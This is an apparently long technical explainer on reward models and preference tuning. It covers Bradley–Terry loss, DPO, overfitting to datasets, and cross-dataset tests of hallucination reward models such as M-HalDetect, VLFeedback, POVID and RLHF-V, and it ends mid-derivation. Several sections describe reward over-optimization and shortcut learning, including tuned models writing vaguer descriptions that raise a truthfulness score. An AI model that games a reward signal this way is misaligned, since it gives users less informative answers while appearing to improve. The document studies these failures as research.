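# Overfitting in reward models trained and tested on similar data, and how to test whether mitigation gains transfer to new domains

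## Reward models, preference tuning and two kinds of overfitting

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns numerical scores to an AI system's answers. It learns from comparisons made by people or other AI models, usually recorded as preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and the other rejected. Developers use the scores to pick out good answers or to train the system to produce more of them.

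Researchers also use preference pairs to correct vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. These models are prone to hallucination, which here means stating something the image does not support, such as mentioning a dog when the photograph has none. Preference tuning trains a model further to favour the chosen answers over the rejected ones. If the rejected answers are the ones with hallucinations, the model should hallucinate less afterwards.

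Developers often test both kinds of model on data from the same source as the training data. A model can do well on such a test by learning either the preference behind the labels or some quirk of the dataset, and developers can tell which it learned only by testing it on different data.

### From language model to score

Most reward models begin as language models. A language model turns a text into vectors of numbers, and a last layer converts the final vector into a prediction of the next word. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual conversion: keep the network and add a linear layer on top that outputs a single number. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the result as

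$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $h(x,y)$ the network's last internal vector for the two together, and $w$ a list of weights. The added part can be tiny. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, fitted one with 2,048 weights to a two-billion-parameter vision-language model (reading an intermediate layer instead of the last) and left the rest of the network frozen. With images the construction is the same, except that the image joins the prompt as input. Some reward models write out a verdict in text instead; *MSRL* (2026) calls these generative, and the kind that only outputs a score discriminative.

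Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the training pairs. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

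For example, suppose a reward model scores two answers describing a photograph of a bus. The chosen answer, "a red bus at a stop", scores 1.2, and the rejected answer, "a red bus and two cyclists", scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. If the chosen answer scored 3 points higher than the rejected one, the probability would be 0.95 and the loss 0.05.

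Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change this loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. The loss also never reaches zero, so training can keep widening the gap between the scores in pairs the model already orders correctly.

Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a success, so random scoring has an expected accuracy of 50%.

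### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n: sample $n$ answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The answering model itself stays as it was. Reinforcement learning does change it. The system produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the system's weights toward answers that scored well. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual objective as

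$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much their answers differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model near answers on which the reward model is accurate, which implies that the reward model may be inaccurate elsewhere.

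Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of answers away from the original model's, by a KL divergence that depends only on $n$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. They also found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

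### How DPO makes the tuned model its own reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective above has a known exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best model is the starting model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

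$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley–Terry probability uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, the term cancels. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model being tuned, and let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which tuning has changed the probability of answer $y$. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two models' probabilities:

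$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big].$$

The quantity $\beta\log\rho(y)$ is the implicit reward of the tuned model. It is high for answers that tuning has made more likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and tuning has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.14, which gives the correct choice a probability of only 0.53. Training to reduce the loss therefore continues to increase the difference. Because a DPO-tuned model can score pairs in this way, it can overfit in the same ways as an explicit reward model.

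### Overfitting to the examples and overfitting to the dataset

Researchers use "overfitting" for two failures with different causes. In one, overfitting to the examples, a reward model is accurate on its training pairs but less accurate on unseen pairs from the same dataset. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves that with limited data, fully minimizing the training loss can leave a large loss on the wider population of comparisons.

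This failure looks manageable in practice. According to *A Long Way to Go* (2023), earlier work found that training for a single pass over the data was the most effective way to avoid it, though the paper's own reward models lost little held-out accuracy even after five passes. Gao and colleagues found that four passes gave no better final result than a single pass, but that a single pass over four times as much data gave a substantially better result.

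The other failure is overfitting to the dataset, where a model is accurate on unseen pairs from its own dataset but much less accurate on pairs from another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) distinguishes between testing on the source domain (the one the model was trained on), which shows whether the model learned that domain's preferences, and testing on a new target domain, which shows whether what it learned is still useful when prompts, answer styles or dataset artefacts change.

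Some invented accuracies show why an ordinary held-out split detects only overfitting to the examples:

| Reward model | Training pairs | Unseen pairs, same dataset | Pairs from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 70% | 66% |
| B | 86% | 85% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 79% | 75% |

Model A loses 27 points on unseen pairs from its own dataset, so any held-out split would reveal its overfitting. Model B loses only one point on unseen pairs from its own dataset, but another 25 on the other dataset. A developer who saw only the first two columns would choose B, even though it does worst of the three on the other dataset. Scores in the last column may also be lower because the second dataset is harder or has noisier labels, but Model C scores 75% on it, so this can't explain most of B's drop.

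A random held-out split doesn't reveal that a reward model relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being the reason for the preference. Suppose annotators preferred the more accurate answer in every pair, and that answer was also the longer one in 80% of pairs. A model that scores answers only by length gets 80% accuracy on the training pairs. It also gets 80% on the held-out pairs, because a random split preserves the proportion. A larger held-out set would only make that estimate more precise. The same model gets 50% on a dataset where length and accuracy are unrelated, and less than 50% where accurate answers are usually shorter.

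Li and colleagues produced such models while looking for cheap training data. They used real image captions as the chosen answers and tried several sources of rejected ones. When the rejected caption came from a different image, the reward model reached 99% accuracy in training but scored below the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench, a public test set. They attribute this to a shortcut based on length and style. When people wrote the chosen captions and a vision-language model wrote the rejected ones, the reward model scored 36% on the same benchmark, well below chance. When they used that model for best-of-n selection, it picked the more hallucinated caption in every setting they tried. In-distribution accuracy didn't help with tuning either, because all 540 combinations of training settings in one sweep reached at least 99.5%.

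### What can change between training and test

Domain shift is any change between training and test data in the images, prompts, answering models, annotators or preference criteria. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on text, divides such changes into response, question and domain shift. Its "domain shift" covers only changes in subject matter, which is narrower than the definition used here.

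Response shift happens when the answers come from a model with a different style. For example, Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps than Qwen models, so answers from one family are unfamiliar to a reward model trained on the other's. The survey reports that accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when Levine and colleagues replaced some words in the answers with random ones.

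Question shift is a change in the difficulty or wording of prompts within one subject. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered the score of Levine and colleagues' reward model by about two points. Prompts and the models that answer them often change together, so Hong and colleagues test every combination of old and new prompts with old and new models. As an example of a change in subject, Liu and colleagues cite a reward model for mathematical reasoning that generalized to physics and chemistry but did significantly worse on psychology and history.

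A reward model can still be useful under distribution shift. The survey also describes reward models that were trained on easy mathematics problems and improved results on harder ones by 8 to 10% over a plain majority vote when used to weight votes among sampled answers.

The survey's scheme has no separate category for images. Moving from holiday photographs to charts or medical scans changes the question and usually the subject. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) measured a drop in accuracy from one multimodal preference dataset to another.

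Differences in annotators and preference criteria fit the scheme less well, because they can change the label without changing the prompt or either answer. If one group of annotators rewards caution and another rewards completeness, they can give the same pair opposite labels, and no scorer without information about the group can be right for both. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who trained it, since the model may have learned to exploit quirks in their labelling.

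Datasets also differ in purpose. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained the same small scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four on a general-purpose dataset. Accuracy was partly explained by how well the training comparisons connected to the test distribution, and the paper links this to the safety focus of two of the training sets.

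Current reward models often fail to use the criterion stated in a prompt, even though it should remove the ambiguity. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on tasks that each had four answers in different styles, with prompts that each made one style the right one. The best model ordered 70% of pairs correctly and put the right answer first of four 49% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and 25%.

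### Why optimization makes the weakness worse

Accuracy is an average over pairs, while optimization selects for the highest score. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a flaw that the reward model scores as excellent. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw barely lowers accuracy. But with best-of-100 sampling, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate has the flaw, in which case a flawed candidate is selected. With best-of-500, the chance is above 99%.

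Gao and colleagues measured this effect, which they call over-optimization, in which pushing up a reward model's score eventually makes true quality level off or fall. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its choices. As they selected more strongly for a small model's score, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. They fitted this curve on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it held in a later test with 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores.

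Over-optimization is closely related to domain shift. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model learns from the starting model's answers but then scores the tuned model's. Because no reward model reproduces human preferences perfectly, the best fit to the old answers is generally not the best fit to the new ones, and even unlimited data from the starting model would not fix that. They retrained the reward model on the same labeled comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the tuned model was likely to produce. On a summarization task, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model.

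More data does help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove for a simplified setting that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Their experiments increased $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, which raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. In the full bound, $M$ is multiplied by a factor $p$ that reflects how much the possible answers to different prompts overlap, and so how well comparisons carry over between prompts. If they carry over a tenth as well, the effect on the bound is the same as having a tenth as many comparisons.

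*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which presents a family of reasoning models, reports the problem in ordinary training. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often made reinforcement learning unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team used only prompts from the reward model's dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

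Evidence is mixed on whether held-out tests can predict over-optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust to it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), however, the reward model with the highest held-out loss was not over-optimized, while others with lower loss were. The differences in loss were small, so the two results may be compatible, but they give little reason to use held-out loss to choose between similar reward models.

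Optimization does not always lead to decline. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward stayed slightly below the true share of correct answers through all 100 steps of reinforcement learning. However, the run was short and used questions with an answer key, which are an easier case than open-ended description.

For image captions, Li and colleagues got their best results by training the reward model on the answering model's own successes and failures. Using this reward model to select captions cut hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR, a measure of how often captions mention objects that are not in the image. But it scored only 61.5% on the public benchmark VL-RewardBench, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two earlier versions that had not reduced hallucination.

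## M-HalDetect: a hallucination reward model trained and tested on the same kind of image

M-HalDetect is a dataset of image descriptions in which people marked the parts that the image does not support. Gunjal, Yin and Bas built it at the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023), used it to train reward models and to tune a vision-language model. One of the reward models also reduced hallucination in two vision-language models whose answers were not in its training data. But every test used the same kind of photograph as in training, so the results don't show how much of the benefit depends on these images.

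### Images, descriptions and labels

Gunjal and colleagues took 4,000 images from the 2014 validation set of COCO (Common Objects in Context), a standard collection of everyday photographs. They avoided COCO's training set because vision-language models might have memorized its images. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model released in 2023, generated four descriptions of each image, 16,000 in all. Some of the instructions it was given came from the training data of another model, LLaVA. InstructBLIP's responses to these were not very varied, perhaps because it had trained on the same data, so the team added its own instructions. All the instructions asked for some kind of description.

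Ten annotators divided the descriptions into segments and labelled each accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. "Analysis" covers subjective remarks that nobody can check against the image, such as that a scene feels peaceful. Implausible analysis counts as inaccurate, and unmarked words count as accurate. In *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024) estimate from the original results that annotators agreed on about 86% of segments.

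Gunjal and colleagues used 3,200 images for training and 800 for testing. Because they split the data by image, a reward model couldn't do well on the test by memorizing training photographs. But both sets drew on the same photograph collection, instructions, answering model and annotators, so this is an in-distribution test.

### From sentence labels to a passage score

The reward model is InstructBLIP with its word-predicting layer replaced by a classifier. It takes the image, the instruction and the description, and outputs a probability for each class at the end of every sentence. In training, a sentence counted as inaccurate if any of its segments was labelled inaccurate or unsure. The team trained a binary version, which merges analysis with accurate content, and a ternary version, which keeps analysis as a separate class. Both learn from labels on single sentences, whereas a Bradley–Terry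 model learns from comparisons.

To choose between whole descriptions, the team needed one number for each. For a description with $m$ sentences, they used

$$s(x,y) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the model's probability that sentence $j$ contains no hallucination. A perfect score is 0 and higher is worse, so best-of-n keeps the description with the lowest score.

Averaging avoids penalizing a description just for having more sentences, but it also lets safe sentences dilute doubtful ones. A description with two sentences, each with a 0.5 probability of being free of hallucination, scores 0.69, where lower is better. Adding two safe sentences at 0.98 each improves the score to 0.36, even though both doubtful sentences remain.

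On the 800 held-out images, the binary model classified 79.2% of sentences correctly and the ternary model 71.4%. A binary model that classified segments, using boundaries supplied by the annotators, reached 83.9%. Annotators agreed with each other an estimated 86% of the time, so there was little left to gain on this test. More data of the same kind had also nearly stopped helping. When only the last three layers of the language model were tuned, increasing the training data from a quarter of the set to half raised accuracy by one point, and using all of it added another 0.15 points. More varied photographs might still have improved the model, but a test on COCO images alone is a poor way to detect that.

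### Fine-grained DPO

Gunjal and colleagues also tuned InstructBLIP directly on the labels. M-HalDetect has labelled segments instead of the preference pairs that ordinary DPO needs. Their variant, fine-grained DPO, treats each segment as a training example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta k)\big], \qquad k = \begin{cases} \phantom{-}r & \text{if the segment is preferred}\\ -r & \text{if it is dispreferred}\end{cases}$$

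$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $y$ is one segment, and $x$ is everything before it, including the image and the instruction. The loss falls when tuning makes accurate segments more likely than under the original model and inaccurate ones less likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value the team used, halving the probability of an inaccurate segment lowers its loss from 0.69 to 0.53.

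The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in DPO because DPO compares responses in pairs. Fine-grained DPO doesn't use pairs, so it leaves out the term even though it doesn't cancel. Working without pairs lets an otherwise good description with one false clause supply both positive and negative training signal, instead of being rejected as a whole.

The team tried two ways of handling analysis. One ignored those segments, and the other treated them as dispreferred, like hallucinations.

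### Results on 50 more COCO photographs

For the main evaluation, people labelled new descriptions of 50 COCO validation images that were not in M-HalDetect. The image source was the same, and so was the task, since the evaluation used the dataset's instructions and labelling rules. The measure was the share of words, excluding analysis, that were truthful.

The table below gives the human results and the relative reductions calculated from them. The DPO row is for the version that ignored analysis. Each baseline is the untuned model's output without random sampling.

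| Answering model | Method | Truthful share | Reduction in hallucinated share | Reduction in reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Fine-grained DPO | 0.71 → 0.83 | 41% | 51% |
| InstructBLIP | Best-of-16 | 0.71 → 0.82 | 38% | 63% |
| InstructBLIP | Best-of-64 | 0.71 → 0.87 | 55% | 73% |
| LLaVA | Best-of-16 | 0.805 → 0.834 | 15% | 58% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Best-of-16 | 0.476 → 0.707 | 44% | 53% |

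For InstructBLIP with best-of-64, for example, the hallucinated share fell from 0.29 to 0.13, or by 55%. The paper's abstract gives the same figures as this table for fine-grained DPO, best-of-64 and LLaVA, but 57% for mPLUG-Owl. That doesn't match the reported shares, in which hallucinated content fell from 0.524 to 0.293, or by 44%. It also doesn't match the 49% relative rise in truthful content or the 53% fall in the reward model's score. The version that Gunjal and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2024 also gives 57% in its abstract.

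People judged InstructBLIP's best-of-64 descriptions more truthful than its best-of-16 ones, so there is no sign of over-optimization up to 64 samples. But 64 samples is fairly weak optimization. The team left reinforcement learning with the reward model to future work.

### How well the reward model worked on other models' answers

The three answering models can be compared directly at best-of-16, where the truthful share rose by 0.11 for InstructBLIP, 0.23 for mPLUG-Owl and 0.03 for LLaVA. LLaVA gained the least partly because it had much less hallucination to remove, but its relative reduction in hallucination was also the smallest, at 15% compared with 38% for InstructBLIP.

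For LLaVA, selecting descriptions with the reward model lowered the model's own score by 58%, but hallucination as judged by people fell by only 15%. The first percentage is a change in average negative log probability per sentence and the second is a change in a share of words, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure how much the reward model overstated the improvement. Comparing the answering models avoids this problem. Selection reduced the reward model's score by similar proportions for InstructBLIP (63%) and LLaVA (58%), but the human-judged improvement was much smaller for LLaVA. One possible explanation is that LLaVA's remaining errors were of a kind that was rare in the InstructBLIP descriptions the reward model was trained on.

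The reward model's scores also seem to mean somewhat different things for different answering models, so using them to rank models can give the wrong order. LLaVA with best-of-16 scores better than InstructBLIP with best-of-64 (0.159 against 0.26, where lower is better), yet people found it less truthful (0.834 against 0.87). Ordinary LLaVA also scores better than the tuned InstructBLIP (0.383 against 0.48), and people again found it less truthful (0.805 against 0.83).

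Still, Gunjal and colleagues report that the scores correlate strongly with human judgement. Across the 12 settings in their results, the correlation is −0.91 (negative because a low score is good). But this is a correlation between averages, and the settings include deliberately bad ones, such as the worst of 64 descriptions. It doesn't show that the model can reliably choose between two similar descriptions of one image.

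Fifty images are also too few to measure small differences reliably. If the truthful share varied between descriptions with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of an average over 50 images would be 0.028, almost as large as LLaVA's gain. mPLUG-Owl's gain is about eight times that error. Transfer to a new answering model is therefore well supported for mPLUG-Owl but uncertain for LLaVA.

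### Subjective remarks and generic descriptions

In early experiments, the binary reward model gave low scores to hallucinations, as intended, but very high scores to subjective analysis. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that recognizing a subjective remark as free of hallucination is much easier than checking a factual claim against the image. Using this model to select descriptions would therefore favour those with more subjective remarks and fewer facts.

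Held-out accuracy did not reveal this problem. When the team merged the ternary model's accurate and analysis classes, it performed about as well as the binary model on the same test. The team saw the problem only when they looked at which descriptions got the best scores. They chose the ternary model for selection because of how the two models treated analysis.

Treating analysis as dispreferred in fine-grained DPO didn't work either. The tuned model's truthful share was 0.70, against 0.71 before tuning, and it fell to 0.58 when the model sampled its answers at random. The version that ignored analysis reached 0.83, or 0.75 with random sampling. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the difference arises because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a subjective sentence. If tuning makes that sentence less likely, the model may keep writing after it has run out of accurate things to mention.

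Even with the successful methods, the team saw "hints of overfitting to our training objective", with descriptions that were slightly more generic than before and perhaps less precise. Their measure of truthfulness can't detect this. Suppose a model writes 100 words, of which 71 are truthful, and after tuning writes 60 words, of which 50 are truthful. The truthful share rises from 0.71 to 0.83, but the reader gets 21 fewer truthful words. Replacing "a red double-decker bus" with "a vehicle" can also raise the share, if the model sometimes gets the colour or type wrong. Any test of such a method therefore needs to control for informativeness.

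In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of detail with a different reward model, which was not trained on M-HalDetect. They used it to choose each sentence from 30 candidates as a newer LLaVA model wrote its description. On COCO images, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 15.1% to 4.5%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 81.3% to 76.0%. On AMBER, a benchmark whose images contain about half as many detectable objects, the hallucination rate fell from 7.6% to 3.4%, while coverage of real objects rose from 49.3% to 52.4%. The loss of detail therefore depended on the images too, which a test on COCO alone would not have shown.

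### Evidence from beyond COCO

Gunjal and colleagues showed that labels on one model's descriptions can help select better descriptions from other models. They did not test on charts, screenshots, medical scans or any other kind of image, or on tasks such as answering a specific question about a picture. Later work with the dataset has often had the same limitation. Whitehead and colleagues, also at Scale AI, trained new detectors on M-HalDetect and tested them on its held-out portion. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, criticize the dataset for covering only image captioning. In April 2026, *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) described a multi-domain benchmark for locating hallucinated words in long captions as still missing.

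*MHALO*, a 2025 benchmark by Cai, Gu and colleagues, comes closer to the missing test. The team trained a detector, HaloDet-4B, on 17,120 examples. Of these, 7,387 came from M-HalDetect and the rest from RLHF-V, another set of image descriptions and answers, and from mathematical problems. The detector marks the hallucinated words in an answer, and a marked span counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the span a human marked. The team compared the detector with general-purpose models on held-out M-HalDetect examples and on 155 examples from three datasets outside its training data.

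HaloDet-4B scored 47% on M-HalDetect and 61% on the outside examples, but the outside examples were easier for the other models too, so the higher score doesn't show that it transferred without loss. Its lead over the best general-purpose model shrank from 14 points on M-HalDetect to about 1 point on the outside examples. On a separate measure, recognizing answers with no hallucination at all, its 23-point lead became a tie.

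This is weak evidence that the detector learned M-HalDetect's particular images and labelling habits. The outside set is small, and M-HalDetect's contribution can't be isolated because the detector was trained on a mix of data. HaloDet-4B also led by only 4 points on held-out examples from RLHF-V, which was in its training data too, so familiarity with a dataset can't be the only influence on the size of the lead.

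Results from a more recent detector hint at something similar. On a measure that gives credit for partial matches, the 8-billion-parameter model in *HalluScope* (2026) averages 64% across MHALO, slightly above HaloDet-4B's 63%. But on the M-HalDetect portion it scores 47%, well below HaloDet-4B's 56%. HaloDet-4B may do better there because it was trained on M-HalDetect, not because it is better at detection in general.

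Mañas and colleagues provide a more direct comparison for a reward model. Their model ordered 82% of pairs correctly on held-out data from its four training datasets, but only 68% on VLFeedback, a preference dataset it had not seen. They consider this 14-point drop normal for a well-behaved reward model. Some of it may come from harder pairs or different preference criteria in VLFeedback.

Training a model on each of two datasets and testing both models on both datasets helps separate such causes from overfitting. *Teaching with Lies* (2025) did this for hallucination in text, using MedHallu and HaluEval. On MedHallu, the detector trained on MedHallu had an accuracy of 78% and the one trained on HaluEval 64%. On HaluEval, their accuracies were 59% and 79%, respectively. Each comparison uses a single test set, so a difference in difficulty between the datasets can't explain the gaps of 14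 and 20 points. A detector trained on both datasets performed well on both.

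## Multimodal reward models moved between three preference datasets

Swapping training and test sets also works for reward models that judge answers about images. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Zichao Li, Xueru Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets and tested every model on all three. On average, the models ordered 91.4% of pairs correctly on their own dataset but 68.1% on the others. The team attributes much of this drop to shortcuts in the wording of the answers, which let a model identify the preferred answer without using the image.

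### Three ways to make preference pairs

The three datasets all contain questions about images and requests for descriptions, but their makers produced the labels in different ways.

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) contains about 82,000 instructions for images, including everyday photographs, documents and medical scans. At least four vision-language models from a pool of 12 answered each instruction. OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4V then rated the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics.

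Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) built POVID in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They used about 17,000 answers from LLaVA's training data as the chosen answers, and had GPT-4V rewrite each one with plausible mistakes to make the rejected answers. It added errors such as objects that often appear in similar scenes, false relationships or wrong colours.

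For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rewrite only the hallucinated parts of a model's answer. The corrected version is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one. The dataset started with 1,400 examples and later grew to about 5,700, with answers from more models and more kinds of image, according to the release notes, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback* (2023).

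Zichao Li's team used the larger version. They held out 1,000 instructions from VLFeedback and 400 from each of the other datasets, and made sure no test image appeared in training. They started each reward model from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with about eight billion parameters, and trained it for one pass over the training data with the Bradley–Terry loss.

### How to read the three-by-three matrix

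Each row below is a reward model, and each column is a test set. The bold diagonal shows "home" tests, in which a model is tested on its own dataset. The other six cells show "away" tests.

| Training dataset | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Away average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | **87.1%** | 89.5% | 69.0% | 79.3% |
| POVID | 60.0% | **100.0%** | 47.8% | 53.9% |
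| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | **87.0%** | 71.3% |

Comparing scores within a column avoids differences in test difficulty. The VLFeedback model scored higher on POVID (89.5%) than on VLFeedback (87.1%), but its POVID score was still 10.5 points below the POVID model's 100%.

Test difficulty doesn't distort the overall 23.2-point gap between home and away results either, because each test set provides one of the three home results and two of the six away results.

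The POVID model overfits the most, with 100.0% accuracy on its own dataset and 47.8% on RLHF-V. The team describes the 47.8% as worse than random, but with 400 test pairs the standard error is 2.5 points, so the result is consistent with guessing.

### Dataset size explains little

The VLFeedback model transferred best, and it also had the most training data, with 79,000 instructions compared with 16,000 for POVID and 5,000 for RLHF-V. To test whether size was the reason, the team retrained it on random subsets. Its away average was 78.8% with 3,000 instructions and 78.4% with 5,000, almost the same as the 79.3% it reached with all 79,000.

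Each VLFeedback instruction comes with several answers and yields about five pairs, so counting instructions understates the dataset's size. But 3,000 instructions would still supply only about 15,000 pairs, slightly fewer than POVID has. The model trained on that subset ordered 67.3% of RLHF-V pairs correctly, about 20 points more than the POVID model. The comparison with the RLHF-V model is less even, because 5,000 VLFeedback instructions would supply about 24,000 pairs and RLHF-V has only one pair per instruction.

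*BaseReward* (2025) also reports large differences between reward models trained on different datasets, on both multimodal and text-only benchmarks.

### Accuracy without the image

A reward model that has learned to check answers against images should lose much of its accuracy when the images are removed. Zichao Li's team removed them in training, in testing or in both, and measured accuracy on test data from the same dataset as the training data.

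| Image in training | Image in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | – |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |

Models trained and tested without images lost only 1.2 points, so the text of these datasets is almost enough to predict the labels. The standard models (bottom row) were trained with images but lost only 2.8 points when tested without them, so they must have learned to rely largely on text.

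Raw accuracy can make such comparisons hard to interpret, because guessing already earns 50%. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with a measure called blind retention:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c},$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. The correction can matter a great deal. Without images, a small vision-language model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on the benchmark BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of another, MathVerse. After correction the figures were 27% and 66%, so BLINK depends on the image far more.

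The correction changes little for the standard reward models in the bottom row. They kept 88% of their above-chance accuracy on VLFeedback, 98% on POVID and 93% on RLHF-V.

High accuracy without an image doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, because some false statements are implausible whatever the picture shows, and learning to recognize them is useful on other data too. But the text-only models generalized poorly to the other datasets, so much of what they learned must have been specific to their training dataset.

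A text-only model identified the corrected answer in RLHF-V 85.5% of the time. This is more surprising than the POVID result because the two RLHF-V answers differ only where a person fixed something, which Yu and colleagues expected would exclude superficial cues.

### How injected errors leave a trace in the text

One of POVID's published examples shows two men in a small boat, one of them watching television. The chosen answer describes the scene. To make the rejected answer, GPT-4V added fishing poles to this description, which are plausible in a boat but absent from the image. The rejected answer mentions the poles three times, ends with a remark about what they add to the men's relaxing day, and is about a fifth longer than the chosen answer.

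A reward model could learn to check the image for the missing poles, or it could learn that answers with extra descriptive detail tend to be rejected, which is easier and works just as well on POVID. Zichao Li's team found signs of the easier rule when they slightly modified both answers in one POVID pair. Neither the standard model nor the text-only model scored the chosen answer higher.

Li and colleagues, whose *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* used image captions as free training data, give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the chosen answers to a prompt come from a distribution $p$, the rejected ones come independently from a distribution $q$, and the model can represent any scoring function. The score that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss is then

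$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + C,$$

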